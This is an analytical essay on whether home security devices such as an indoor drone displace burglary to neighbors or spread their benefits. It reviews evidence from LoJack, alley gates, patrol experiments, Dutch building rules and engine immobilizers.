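Most of the benefit of LoJack went to car owners who had not bought it. If thefts fall by the same proportion among all cars and 2% have a tracker, each theft avoided among cars with LoJack comes with 49 avoided among other cars, a diversion share of −49. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and that one more LoJack in a high-crime area could bring society benefits worth as much as 15 times its social cost. Insurers gave discounts for LoJack, but nowhere near enough to reward buyers for the benefit to others, so people bought too few, as Shavell predicted.

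The cities that got LoJack were not chosen at random. They had about 50% more car theft per resident than the average of all 57, and a city with an unusually bad problem may improve without help. The company also needed an agreement with the local police before entering a market, and a force that agreed may have been taking car theft more seriously in other ways. For these reasons, the exact size of the result is less certain than its direction.

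### When thieves know what to avoid

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) examines nearly the same technology that Ayres and Levitt studied, but in a case where thieves knew which cars to avoid. In Mexico, LoJack gave Ford the exclusive right to its trackers. Starting in 2001, Ford installed them free in certain models sold in four states, which contain Mexico City and Guadalajara. The cars had no stickers there either, but Ford's dealers advertised which models had the device, so a thief could recognize a protected car by its model.

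He matched insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 through 2004 to sales by state, model and year. Because diversion could affect any control group, he compared each group of cars with its own past and allowed for trends in each state. Ford charged the same price for a model nationwide, so buyers had not selected themselves into the program by paying extra.

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or 22 a year. These figures give a diversion share of 0.18. Among those states, the risk of theft rose by 156% where the capital was within 320 kilometers of the nearest LoJack state's capital. Gonzalez-Navarro could not detect a change in states farther away.

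These results are consistent with thieves stealing cars for parts. Someone who needs a door for a Ford Windstar has little use for a Volkswagen, so the thief travels to find a Windstar without a tracker. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. Thefts of other models in the four LoJack states fell by an estimated 298 a year, with a standard error of 236, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 760 fewer thefts to 165 more. An increase of 165 would have more than offset the reduction of 119, so the true diversion share could be well above 0.18 or far below zero.

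Burglars can probably switch targets more easily than thieves who supply Windstar doors, because cash and jewelry from one house are as good as from another, and the next unprotected house is down the street rather than in the next state. A visible home device may therefore divert a larger share of crime than the 0.18 found in Mexico.

*The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about bank robberies, using robbery records and the dates when Italian banks hired or dismissed guards between 2000 and 2009. A uniformed guard outside a branch reduced its chance of a robbery by 35% to 40%, but an immediate increase in robberies at nearby unguarded banks offset more than half of that reduction. Guarded banks nearby saw no increase. The effect is difficult to isolate because banks hire guards partly when they expect trouble, although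 detailed information on timing and location helps. An armed robber also has more to fear from a guard than a burglar has from a small drone. Still, banks, like houses, can't move, and robbers can inspect them from the street.

Two other findings from Mexico complicate the theory. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves could no longer know whether a given car's tracker was active, but thefts were still 44% lower in the second year, compared with 51% in the first. Thieves may not have heard that many subscriptions had lapsed, or a 60% chance of meeting a tracker may deter them almost as much as certainty. If the second explanation is right, a neighborhood could get most of the deterrence without drones in every home.

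Ford had also hoped that free trackers would attract buyers, but the models' market share did not rise, and it cancelled the program in 2006. Across all the cars in the data, about seven in every 1,000 were stolen each year, close to the American burglary rate for homes. Halving such a small risk saves an insured owner very little. The households in Shavell's model would notice that saving and race to get it, but real ones may not bother.

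### The Memphis permit list

In December 2008 a Memphis newspaper, the *Commercial Appeal*, put a searchable list of Tennessee's handgun carry permits on its website. It gave names and zip codes but no street addresses. The page got about five views a day until February 2009, when a shooting at a shopping center drew attention to the list and the National Rifle Association campaigned against it. That month the page got nearly 590,000 views.

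Until then, a gun in a Memphis home had been protection that burglars couldn't see. The association argued that publishing the list would endanger permit holders and everyone else, because criminals who can't tell who is armed have to be careful with everyone. The newspaper replied that burglars would be unlikely to choose a house where they knew the owner might have a gun. *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) compared burglaries in 54 zip codes during the 15 weeks before and the 15 weeks after the publicity.

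In the third of zip codes with the most permits, burglaries fell by about 18% relative to the middle third, or almost two a week in each zip code. In the third with the fewest permits, they rose by 1.4 a week relative to the middle third. Burglars seem to have used the list as the newspaper expected, which seems to have led to more burglaries in areas with few permits.

Burglaries in the bottom third of zip codes rose only relative to those elsewhere, because burglary was falling in much of Memphis at the time. Over the 15 weeks after the publicity, an average zip code in the middle third had about 23 fewer burglaries than in the 15 weeks before, and one in the top third had about 52 fewer. In the bottom third, the number fell by about two. Acquisti and Tucker interpret this as burglars moving into areas that would otherwise have shared in the decline. If the decline would not have reached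 those areas anyway, there was no diversion.

Several checks support their interpretation. Permits too new to appear on the website had no clear connection with burglary. Neither Jackson, Mississippi, nor St. Louis showed the same pattern, although Acquisti and Tucker had to estimate how many permits each zip code there would have had. Assaults and shootings, which burglars' research would not affect, did not change.

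Other checks are less reassuring. Zip codes with more permits already had more burglaries, so a general decline in burglary would remove more burglaries from them. When Acquisti and Tucker measured both permits and burglaries per home, the benefit in high-permit areas vanished, and only the relative increase in low-permit areas remained. When they allowed each zip code its own trend, the estimated benefit shrank from 1.9 burglaries a week to 0.5, which they could not distinguish from zero. The crime figures came from SpotCrime, a website that collects police and press reports. Acquisti and Tucker could not check them against police records because the Memphis police would not take part in the study.

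The evidence that burglars turned toward areas with few gun permits is somewhat stronger than the evidence that areas with many permits became safer. Neither result applies directly to drones, since a burglar who meets an armed householder risks his life. The study is more useful as a warning about publishing which places are protected. A map of homes with security cameras would give burglars similar information, and would help them more if it showed addresses.

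### Is a home drone visible or hidden?

Whether Ring's indoor drone sends burglars to other houses depends partly on what launches it. If a door sensor launches it, the drone works like Shavell's safe, which reduces what the burglar takes but does not influence his choice of house. If an outdoor camera launches it, he may see the drone in time to go elsewhere, so it works like bars on the window. A doorbell camera may also lead him to guess there is a drone inside.

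Hidden drones could in principle protect homes that don't have one. The thief from the earlier arithmetic expected to gain $250 at an ordinary house and lose $200 at one with a drone, and he had something else to do that was worth $100. Suppose he can't tell which homes have drones. If a share *h* of them do, he can expect

*250(1 − h) − 200h = 250 − 450h*

from a house chosen at random. This falls below $100 once *h* is more than a third. At that point he gives up on the whole neighborhood, including the two thirds of homes with no protection at all. If he could see the drones, he would go on making $250 at those homes.

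This probably overstates the drone's effect, because a burglar who sees it can leave immediately. If he loses only the $50 of effort he has already spent, his expected gain is 250 − 300*h*, and more than half of all homes would need a drone before he stopped. A car thief can't avoid LoJack this way, because he doesn't know the tracker is there and may drive the car straight to his garage. If 2% of homes had drones, a burglar who broke into 50 homes in a year would have a 64% chance of meeting at least one. But LoJack's large benefits came with arrests, and to match them a hidden drone would have to lead to many more arrests than doorbell cameras have so far.

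Hidden drones can't deter a burglar who has never heard of them. Professional thieves might learn from experience or from each other how common the drones are, but impulsive burglars may not think about drones unless they see one.

### Signs, decoys and shared footage

An owner can reveal a hidden drone with a window sign for almost nothing. Shavell pointed out that owners have good reason to do this even if it does no good overall, because the sign diverts burglars to other homes. The imprisoned burglars' opinion of alarm signs suggests that owners may well be right to expect a sign to protect their own homes. But when many buyers post signs, drones that might have protected the neighbors if kept hidden start sending burglars to them.

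Visible precautions can also reveal to thieves how much a home is worth robbing. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (2012) examines this effect, which may lead households to buy too little protection even though it diverts thieves. That would fit the English and Welsh finding that homes with only an alarm had slightly more burglary than homes with no security. Owners may still choose to let thieves see their defenses. *Hide or Show?* (2018) models this choice for owners of more and less valuable property, and proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the defenses are visible.

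A household can also put up a sign without buying the drone. Shavell noted that a car-alarm sticker is reliable only if thieves know that nobody without the alarm can get one. Suppose only one in ten drone signs is genuine. The thief's expected gain is then $205 at a house with a sign and $250 at a house without one. He will still choose the house without a sign, so fake signs divert burglars to other homes just as real ones do.

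That gives everyone else a reason to buy a fake sign. Once every house has a sign, burglars can no longer tell which ones have real drones. Diversion stops, but with only one house in ten protected, $205 is still well above the $100 a burglar could make elsewhere, so he carries on. The amount of deterrence still depends on how much real protection there is. A dummy camera or an empty dock in the window would work the same way as a fake sign, as long as burglars couldn't recognize it as a fake.

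Sharing footage could reduce burglary or displace it. If a video of a burglar's face leads to his arrest, it protects the homes he would have entered next, much as one LoJack protects other people's cars. Households have little reason to consider that benefit when they choose a camera or decide whether to hand over a recording, so there is a case for a subsidy or an insurance discount, as there was with LoJack. But videos posted on a neighborhood app may also show which houses have cameras, and over time burglars could use the posts to learn which homes to avoid. The MIT study of Ring's app found no significant link between posting and crime rates in Los Angeles, so perhaps neither effect is large at present.

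A city or a manufacturer could publish the number of drones in an area while keeping the addresses secret. Burglars would then know that the risk was real without knowing which homes to skip. The second year of the Mexican program resembled this. Trackers were still active in 60% of the cars, and thefts were down 44%. The Memphis list also kept addresses secret, but it let burglars compare zip codes. A single figure for the whole city would give them less to compare, although they could still drive to the next city.

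## What happens to crime in the surrounding area

To test whether burglars have moved, evaluators usually compare whole areas rather than single homes. They track crime in the treated area, which gets the protection, and in a buffer around it, from a block to more than a kilometer wide, where displaced burglars would be most likely to go. They also track crime in a control area, far enough away that the program should not affect it, to estimate what would have happened without the program.

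The weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) combines the three. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield, in *Closing off opportunities for crime*, define it as

*WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)*

where *A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, before (0) and after (1) the program starts. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 70 in the treated area and rise from 100 to 106 in the buffer, while the control area stays at 1,000. Then *B/C* rises by 0.006 and *A/C* falls by 0.03, so the quotient is −0.2, and a fifth of the gain has moved next door. A negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates diffusion of benefits. The diversion share has the opposite sign, so here it would be 0.2.

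Dividing by *C* removes changes that happen everywhere. If burglary fell by 20% across the city for reasons unrelated to the program, the buffer would go from 100 burglaries to 80 and the control area from 1,000 to 800. *B/C* would stay at 0.1, so the quotient would correctly be zero.

The quotient means little unless crime in the treated area falls a lot. If burglaries there had fallen only from 100 to 98, the same six extra burglaries in the buffer would give a quotient of −3, as if each burglary prevented in the treated area had led to three in the buffer.

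### Alley gates in Liverpool

Many English terraced houses back onto a narrow alley that gives burglars access to the back doors. Between 2000 and mid-2003, Liverpool installed more than 3,000 lockable gates around 106 blocks containing roughly 38,000 homes, and only residents got keys. Before the gates went up, burglars entered from the back in 65% of break-ins there.

Burglary fell by 33% in the gated blocks relative to the rest of Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, and by 37% in blocks where the gates had been up for at least a year. Bowers and colleagues estimated that the gates had prevented 875 burglaries by the end of the study. The gates cost £659 each, or about £2,400 per burglary prevented, and should last ten years.

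The city did not choose the blocks at random, and other crime programs were running at the same time. But burglary fell further as the number of gated blocks grew, and the fall was concentrated in break-ins from the back, which gates should prevent. Some burglars may have switched to the front. The share of burglaries through the front rose from 32% to 41%, but the rise did not clearly follow the timing of the gates.

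Bowers and colleagues drew seven rings around the gated blocks, each 200 meters wide. The quotient was +0.40 in the nearest ring, between +0.22 and +0.08 in the next three, −0.03 in the fifth, −0.27 in the sixth and +0.04 in the seventh. Burglary therefore seems to have fallen close to the gates and risen about a kilometer away.

The fall in the nearest ring followed the installation of the gates, which makes it more believable. The rise in the sixth ring did not follow the installation, so something else may have caused it. The timing fit in the fifth ring, but the rise was tiny. The sizes of these changes are also doubtful, because the seven quotients add up to more than 0.5. By the formula, they should add up to the quotient for the whole buffer, which Bowers and colleagues put at +0.13.

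Later studies provide stronger evidence that alley gates reduce burglary than that the benefit spreads to nearby areas. College of Policing's *Alley gating* (2016) summarizes a review of 43 studies for British police. The reviewers pooled the six studies with the best methods and found a significant reduction in burglary. Burglary in the surrounding areas also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the College overstates the result when it calls this a diffusion of benefits.

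An alley gate is like home security in that residents operate it and it works without police. But it physically keeps burglars out, which no indoor drone does, and it protects every house behind it, so a burglar can't simply pick a house whose owner didn't buy protection.

### Private guards in Los Angeles

A business improvement district is a nonprofit organization that property owners set up to pay for extra services in their neighborhood. It can tax every owner in the district, including those who did not want it, so nobody can leave the neighbors to pay. This deals with a problem in Shavell's model, where each household ignores the protection it gives to others.

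In Los Angeles, many of these districts spend heavily on private security. Hollywood's hired armed, retired law-enforcement officers and installed eight cameras for the police to use. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) compares crime in neighborhoods before and after they formed such a district, using yearly figures for 1,072 small police districts from 1994 to 2005.

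Serious crime fell by about 28 incidents a year per neighborhood, or 11%, and robbery fell by 18%. Arrests fell too, so the guards were not just getting the police to arrest more people. Each extra $10,000 spent on security went with 3.4 fewer crimes, or about $3,000 per crime avoided, compared with the earlier estimate of nearly $37,000 per burglary avoided for Ring's drone. Much of that difference is because the guarded neighborhoods had more crime to prevent. The average neighborhood with an improvement district had 249 serious crimes a year.

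Cook and MacDonald found no evidence that crime rose or fell in adjoining areas. That is reassuring, but a rise would have been hard to detect. If half of the 28 avoided crimes had moved to six adjoining neighborhoods with as much crime as the first, each would have had only two or three crimes added to about 250. They also compared the guarded neighborhoods partly with others in the same police division, so any crime that moved there would have made the guards look more effective than they were.

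### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes a place or target to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 observations, because many evaluators looked for several kinds of displacement. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and signs of diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the original target, in 27%. They could also estimate the net effect in 13 studies. When crime moved to the surrounding area, the increase there was, on average, smaller than the reduction in the treated area.

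These figures have done a lot to persuade criminologists that displacement is the exception. The breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, is less comforting. (Its rows add up to 572 observations rather than 574.)

| Kind of shift | Observations | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
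| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for the spatial kind. For the other four kinds combined, evaluators saw displacement in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. These percentages could be too high for crime prevention in general, because evaluators may have looked for these effects mainly where they already suspected them. But target displacement matters most for home security, since a burglar who avoids a house with a drone may well choose another on the same street.

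The percentages also don't measure the size of these effects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a small rise in crime counted as much as a large one. Even if prevention had no effect on the surrounding area, crime there would still rise in some places and fall in others by chance. Reviewers would then find displacement and diffusion about equally often, as Guerette and Bowers did.

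Reviewers of police programs came to similar conclusions with better methods. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 evaluations and pooled the 16 that had figures for a treated area, a buffer and a control. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas and slightly, but not significantly, in the buffers. Researchers have since pooled 20 studies of programs that covered larger areas and found no significant displacement or diffusion.

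The clearest result against displacement comes from the New Deal for Communities, a British program to improve poor neighborhoods. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, evaluators examined 383 buffer zones around these neighborhoods and found that the reduction in crime had spread to 23% of them, while crime had been displaced to only 2%. However, the program tried to improve the whole neighborhood, which might reduce crime in ways that a camera or a lock would not.

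CREST, a British center for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it (55%), and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). More studies found displacement than diffusion, but CREST concluded from the percentages that diffusion is more likely. That doesn't follow, because researchers may have reported on diffusion mainly when they had noticed some.

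The reviews make it hard to believe that nearly all prevented crime reappears nearby. If it did, pooled studies should show crime rising around treated areas, and they don't. The reviews are much weaker evidence that no crime moves at all.

### Why crime might fall next door

One explanation for diffusion is that offenders don't know where the protection ends. A burglar who finds a locked gate across an alley he used last month may assume the next few alleys have gates too, and so avoid houses that have no extra protection.

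Moving also takes effort. Offenders know the streets and escape routes near their homes, their friends' homes and the places they work or shop. Elsewhere, they would have to find suitable houses, work out when people are home and learn new escape routes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses the term "familiarity decay" for the idea that displacement becomes less likely with distance. That would explain why burglars don't all drive to the next town, but it also implies that those who do move will mostly stay close by.

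Many offenders do not go looking for crimes to commit. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a note from the European Crime Prevention Network, gives the example of an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. If its owners install a fence, better locks and automatic lights, some of the people who stole there will stop rather than look for another target. This is plausible for homes too, because many of the burglars in the American prison survey were impulsive. When Bennett and Wright asked English burglars in the 1980s what they did after something stopped them, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

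Offenders who need money for drugs, or who make a living from crime, have more reason to keep looking for another target when they find a home protected. Protection could therefore leave a neighborhood with fewer burglars but a higher proportion of determined ones.

Cook and MacDonald add an economic reason to expect less crime overall. People usually guard their most valuable property best, so a jeweler locks up the diamonds and leaves the costume jewelry on an open rack. A thief who moves from the diamonds to the costume jewelry has been displaced, but he now earns less from stealing, and at some point other work pays better. This argument doesn't apply when the house next door has as much worth stealing as the one with the drone.

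If the first explanation is right, the benefits may also fade. A burglar who overestimates how many houses have protection will avoid some that don't, but he or someone he knows will eventually try one and get away with it. Few evaluators have followed the surrounding area long enough to see whether the benefits last.

### How displacement can escape notice

Suppose a program prevents 30 burglaries a year where it operates, and half of them move to surrounding streets that normally have 300 a year. Burglary there rises by 5%, to 315. But the count also varies by chance, so an evaluator who compares one year with the next can't distinguish a change of less than about 48 from ordinary variation. Even if all 30 burglaries had moved, the evaluator would probably report no significant displacement.

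Pooling studies makes displacement easier to detect. Sixteen such programs would displace 240 burglaries in total, while chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 190. A review of all 16 would therefore have a good chance of detecting it, as long as the burglars had stayed within the buffers and each study had measured its uncertainty correctly.

Burglars may move beyond the buffers. Studies of police patrols have usually looked only 100 to 150 meters from the treated streets, and even the Liverpool rings stopped at 1.4 kilometers. The Mexican car thieves moved hundreds of kilometers to states without LoJack. Offenders may also switch to crimes that police seldom record, such as shoplifting or online fraud, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges.

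If crime moves as far as the control area, the quotient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that burglaries in the treated area fall from 100 to 70, as in the earlier example, but all 30 move to the control area and the buffer stays at 100. Burglaries in the control area rise from 1,000 to 1,030, *B/C* falls from 0.1 to about 0.097, and the quotient is +0.09. An evaluator would report a small diffusion of benefits, even though the program prevented no crime.

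### Two thousand streets in Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran an experiment large enough to detect much smaller changes. For *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the police and the mayor's office to select 1,919 streets with crime problems, counting each stretch between two intersections as a street. Of these, 756 were chosen by lottery and got about twice the usual police patrol time for eight months. The lottery also assigned 201 streets to better lighting and cleaning, including 75 that got the extra patrols as well.

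The researchers then counted reported crimes on the treated streets and on all other streets within 250 meters. They multiplied the average change per street by the number of streets.

| Streets | Change in crimes per street | Number of streets | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra patrols | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| With better services | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Near extra patrols | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
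| Near better services | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |

Crime fell by 101 crimes on the treated streets and rose by 914 around them, for a net increase of 813, or about 2% of all reported crime in the city. None of these changes was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more.

An increase of 0.017 crimes per street over eight months is one extra crime for every 59 streets. Residents would not notice it, and a typical study would miss it. Across 300 surrounding streets, it would mean about five extra crimes. Added up across Bogotá, though, the increase was nearly nine times the reduction on the treated streets.

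The 914 extra crimes can't all have moved from the treated streets, where the estimated reduction was only 101. Either the true reduction was larger than 101, or the true increase was much smaller than 914, or something else raised crime nearby. The estimated increase disappeared when Blattman and colleagues counted how many treated streets were near each untreated one, instead of just whether there were any. Bogotá is therefore poor evidence about what fraction of crime moves, and it's not certain that the patrols reduced crime even where they took place.

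Blattman and colleagues could rule out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2% to 3%, and the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), puts the limit at 2%. That is a disappointing result for a city that had prioritized these streets because they had so much crime.

Property crime and violent crime seem to have responded differently. The best estimates are an increase of 990 property crimes and a decrease of 177 violent ones. Neither change is significant by itself, and the evidence that they differ from each other is moderate (*p* = 0.07). But the pattern makes sense. A phone thief or burglar who wants something to sell still wants it after a patrol car goes by, whereas a drunk who doesn't get into a fight tonight is unlikely to go looking for one on another street.

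The experiment also raises doubts about the studies behind the reviews. Streets near one another tend to be close to the same patrols, so they are not thousands of independent tests. When Blattman and colleagues used ordinary methods that ignore this, displacement appeared large and highly significant. The same mistake in an earlier study could have made a chance fall in nearby crime look like strong evidence of diffusion. They point to a review of police patrols in which eight of 13 estimates for surrounding areas had *p*-values below 0.001, although the typical study treated fewer than 30 places. Their own experiment treated hundreds of streets and never achieved that precision.

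The police patrols were present on a treated street for only about 12% of the day, the city didn't announce which streets it had chosen, and the police made no more arrests there than elsewhere. A home drone is present all day and night, so it may affect its own house more than the patrols affected a street. But if some burglars move, they will spread over many other houses, and the increase at each one will be just as hard to detect.

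### When the nearest alternative is next door

The gates, guards and patrols all protected whole blocks, districts or streets, but people buy home security one household at a time. A burglar who avoids a protected house still has dozens of alternatives inside the treated area, and the weighted displacement quotient doesn't count a move to one of them as displacement.

In the earlier example of 1,000 homes, two of the six burglaries avoided at protected homes moved to homes without the device. An evaluator who treats the 1,000 homes as one area sees burglaries fall from 20 to 16. If burglaries in the buffer don't change, the quotient is zero and the evaluator reports no displacement, even though burglaries at homes without the device rose 20%.

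Mixing protected and unprotected homes also makes it easier for burglars to find another target, and the effort this takes is one of the main reasons crime doesn't move. If a whole neighborhood installs gates, a burglar may have to get to know a different neighborhood. If only every third house has a drone, he can go next door on a street he already knows.

But if burglars can't tell which homes have drones, homes without them on the same street may also benefit. Another burglary program in Liverpool gave some homes extra security, and burglary fell both at those homes and at untreated homes nearby. Few researchers have compared treated and untreated homes this way, though it is the right comparison for home security. Only 14% of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned target displacement. CREST found target displacement in only one study, of a scheme for marking household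 property, after which burglary fell at homes and rose at businesses.

A good test would use two lotteries, one to choose which neighborhoods get drones and another to choose which homes in those neighborhoods get one. Researchers could then compare burglary rates at the homes without drones in the chosen neighborhoods with rates in neighborhoods that have no drones. If the homes near drones are burgled more often, the drones are diverting burglary to them, and if they are burgled less often, the drones are protecting them too.

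Displacement would be hard to detect, again because burglary is rare. Suppose drones go to half the homes in a neighborhood and halve burglary there, from six a year per 1,000 homes to three, and a third of the avoided burglaries move to the other half. Those homes then have seven a year per 1,000 instead of six. Researchers would need about 100,000 homes in each of two comparison groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that increase, compared with 7,800 per group to detect the benefit to drone owners. Even in a district with five times as much burglary, they would need about 20,000 per group to detect the displacement. Burglars who work their way along a street would raise these numbers further, because one active burglar could change the figures for a whole neighborhood.

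## What happens when almost every home is protected

A burglar who avoids a house with a drone can target the house next door instead only if it doesn't have one. At $249.99, many neighbors could afford a drone. If nearly every household bought one, burglars would have few unprotected homes to target.

How close to everyone is close enough depends on how easily burglars can find the exceptions. The thief in the earlier arithmetic expects to gain $250 at an ordinary house, loses money at one with a drone and has an alternative worth $100. Suppose he can see which homes have drones, but checking each house costs him $5 in time and risk. If a share *h* of homes have drones, he checks 1/(1 − *h*) houses on average before he finds one without, so he can expect to make

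*250 − 5/(1 − h)*

At 50% coverage, the search costs him only $10. At 90% it costs $50, and burglary still pays twice as well as his alternative. He keeps burgling the shrinking number of homes without a drone until coverage passes about 97%, then gives up. If each check cost him $20, he would give up at about 87%.

Wide coverage can't make up for weak protection. If a drone only cut a burglar's gain from $250 to $150, he would still break in even when every home had one.

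No city is anywhere near this point with drones. The closest precedents are Dutch houses and European cars, where governments made protection compulsory.

### Burglary-proof doors and windows in the Netherlands

Since 1 January 1999, new homes in the Netherlands have needed certified burglary-proof locks and frames on every door and window that a burglar can easily reach in order to get a building permit. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, treated the rule as a natural experiment, because whether households got the protection depended on when their home was built rather than on how worried they were. Few buyers seem to have chosen a home for its locks, and even real estate agents often did not know whether a home had a security certificate.

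Homes took about two years to build, so the economists counted 2001 as the first year of the new standard. They used national crime surveys from 2005 to 2008, which included 9,784 people living in homes completed since 1993.

| Share of households reporting the crime | Home completed 1993–2000 | Home completed 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed burglary, past two years | 2.15% | 1.61% |
| Completed or attempted burglary, past two years | 4.32% | 4.12% |
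| Theft from a car in the neighborhood, past year | 0.87% | 1.24% |
| Bicycle theft in the neighborhood, past year | 1.83% | 2.16% |

After adjusting for differences between the households, homes and neighborhoods, Vollaard and van Ours estimated that the rule cut the rate of completed burglary by 0.56 percentage points, or 26%. When they included attempts, the reduction was 0.29 points and not statistically significant. Burglars apparently tried the new homes about as often as the older ones but failed more often.

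That result gives little support to the idea that protection discourages burglars from trying. Dutch developers build 95% of homes in batches of 20 or more, so a burglar who failed at one door was usually on a street of equally strong doors. Vollaard and van Ours suggest that burglars could not easily see how strong the doors were. Burglars also don't seem to have learned to avoid new housing developments, although the estimate is rough enough that total attempts and burglaries could have fallen by as much as a quarter.

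The 26% figure has a weakness too, because it depends partly on comparing homes built many years apart, which may differ in other ways. When Vollaard and van Ours looked only at homes completed within two, three or four years of the change, the estimated reduction stayed between 0.47 and 0.85 points but was never statistically significant. But vandalism, which better locks should not affect, showed no similar break in 2001.

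### Where the Dutch burglars might have gone

Vollaard and van Ours found no clear evidence that burglars moved to older homes. They used answers from 57,422 people in homes built before 2001 to check whether those homes were burgled more often where new homes were common.

Suppose new homes make up 10% of a municipality. If every burglary avoided at the new homes had moved to the other 90% of homes, the two-year burglary risk at those homes would have risen by about 0.06 percentage points. The study's estimate for such a municipality is a rise of 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.40. The data are therefore consistent with both complete displacement and no displacement. The estimate for older homes in the same neighborhood is more encouraging. It is a fall of 0.12 points, and the upper end of the interval is just under a 0.06-point rise.

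A switch to other crimes is even harder to rule out. The rule did not cover garages, where many Dutch people keep their bicycles, and people in the building and security trades told the economists that burglars may have turned to garages instead. The adjusted estimates show yearly increases of 0.33 points in bicycle theft and 0.28 points in theft from cars around the new homes. Together these would more than cancel the fall in burglary, which was about 0.28 points a year. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the standard error for bicycle theft is 0.44 points, so the survey probably could not have detected a switch even if every avoided burglary had become a bicycle theft.

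The stronger doors and windows cost about €430 per home. Vollaard and van Ours valued the avoided burglaries at €14 per home in the first year and €460 over 75 years, the average life of a Dutch house. Few windows last that long, and over 40 years the avoided burglaries are worth only about €350. A drone that costs $110 a year, including its subscription, would have to prevent several times as many burglaries as the doors and windows do to pay for itself.

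By the start of 2010, builders had completed about 650,000 of the country's roughly seven million homes under the rule, and VoxEU later put the number at close to a million. The study therefore shows what happens when whole streets are protected, but most homes in the country remained easier targets. Tseloni and colleagues credit the rule with only about 5% of the decline in Dutch burglary over the following decade.

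### Compulsory engine immobilizers

Cars came much closer to universal protection. An engine immobilizer prevents a car from starting unless the key sends the right code, so a thief can't hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, a working paper by the same two economists, estimate that about 20% of new Dutch cars had the device in 1994 and all of them did in 1998. By 2010 almost 90% of the cars on Dutch roads had one. In the United States, which had no such law, only about a third did, even though the device adds no more than €50 to the cost of a car. A low price may not be enough to put drones in nearly every home either, and no government requires them.

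The economists studied thefts of 24 common car models, using records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars of the same model made in different years, allowing for the car's age and for yearly changes in theft. Manufacturers made immobilizers standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, which helped to separate the effect of immobilizers from that of other improvements, such as better locks.

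To measure displacement, van Ours and Vollaard compared thefts of older cars without immobilizers before and after protected versions of the same model went on sale, since a thief who could no longer take a new Volkswagen Golf might take an old one. They estimated that the theft rate for these older cars was 26% higher afterward, though this figure is imprecise. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), they concluded that the device reduced car theft by 40% after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700, which is well below most estimates of what a car theft costs society.

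The allowance for displacement would be too small if thieves turned to unprotected cars of every model at once, because the method would count part of that shift as a general rise in theft. But it could be too large for later years. Farrell (2025) points out in *The great American car crime decline* that the economists measured displacement between 1995 and 1998, when unprotected cars were still easy to find. Farrell expects displacement to have almost disappeared as those cars were scrapped.

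A made-up example shows how much coverage matters. Suppose thieves steal five of every 1,000 cars a year, immobilizers halve a car's risk, and displacement raises the risk for unprotected cars by 26%. When 30% of cars have immobilizers, thieves still steal about 5.2 per 1,000. At 60% coverage they steal 4.0, and at 90% they steal 2.9. The risk to each unprotected car stays the same as coverage grows, but there are fewer such cars. A Home Office comparison of several countries, summarized by Russell Webster on a blog about drugs and crime, similarly found that immobilizers had little effect at first, while thieves switched to older cars, and that theft dropped sharply once most cars had them.

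Even so, some thieves kept stealing cars. In the 2013 analysis, immobilizers reduced theft about twice as much for small, cheap cars as for larger ones, and the effect on executive cars was too small to distinguish from zero. A teenager who wants a ride home gives up when the car won't start, but a professional who can sell a €50,000 car has reason to steal the key first or bring a flatbed truck. Near-universal home protection might similarly end most impulsive burglary while leaving the owners of very valuable property still at risk from professionals.

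A car immobilizer is a better barrier than an indoor drone because it blocks the theft itself, works without any effort from the owner and has no subscription to cancel. A drone can't stop a smash-and-grab, so putting one in every home might make burglaries quicker and less profitable without reducing them as much as immobilizers reduced car theft.

### How much of the fall in car theft was due to immobilizers

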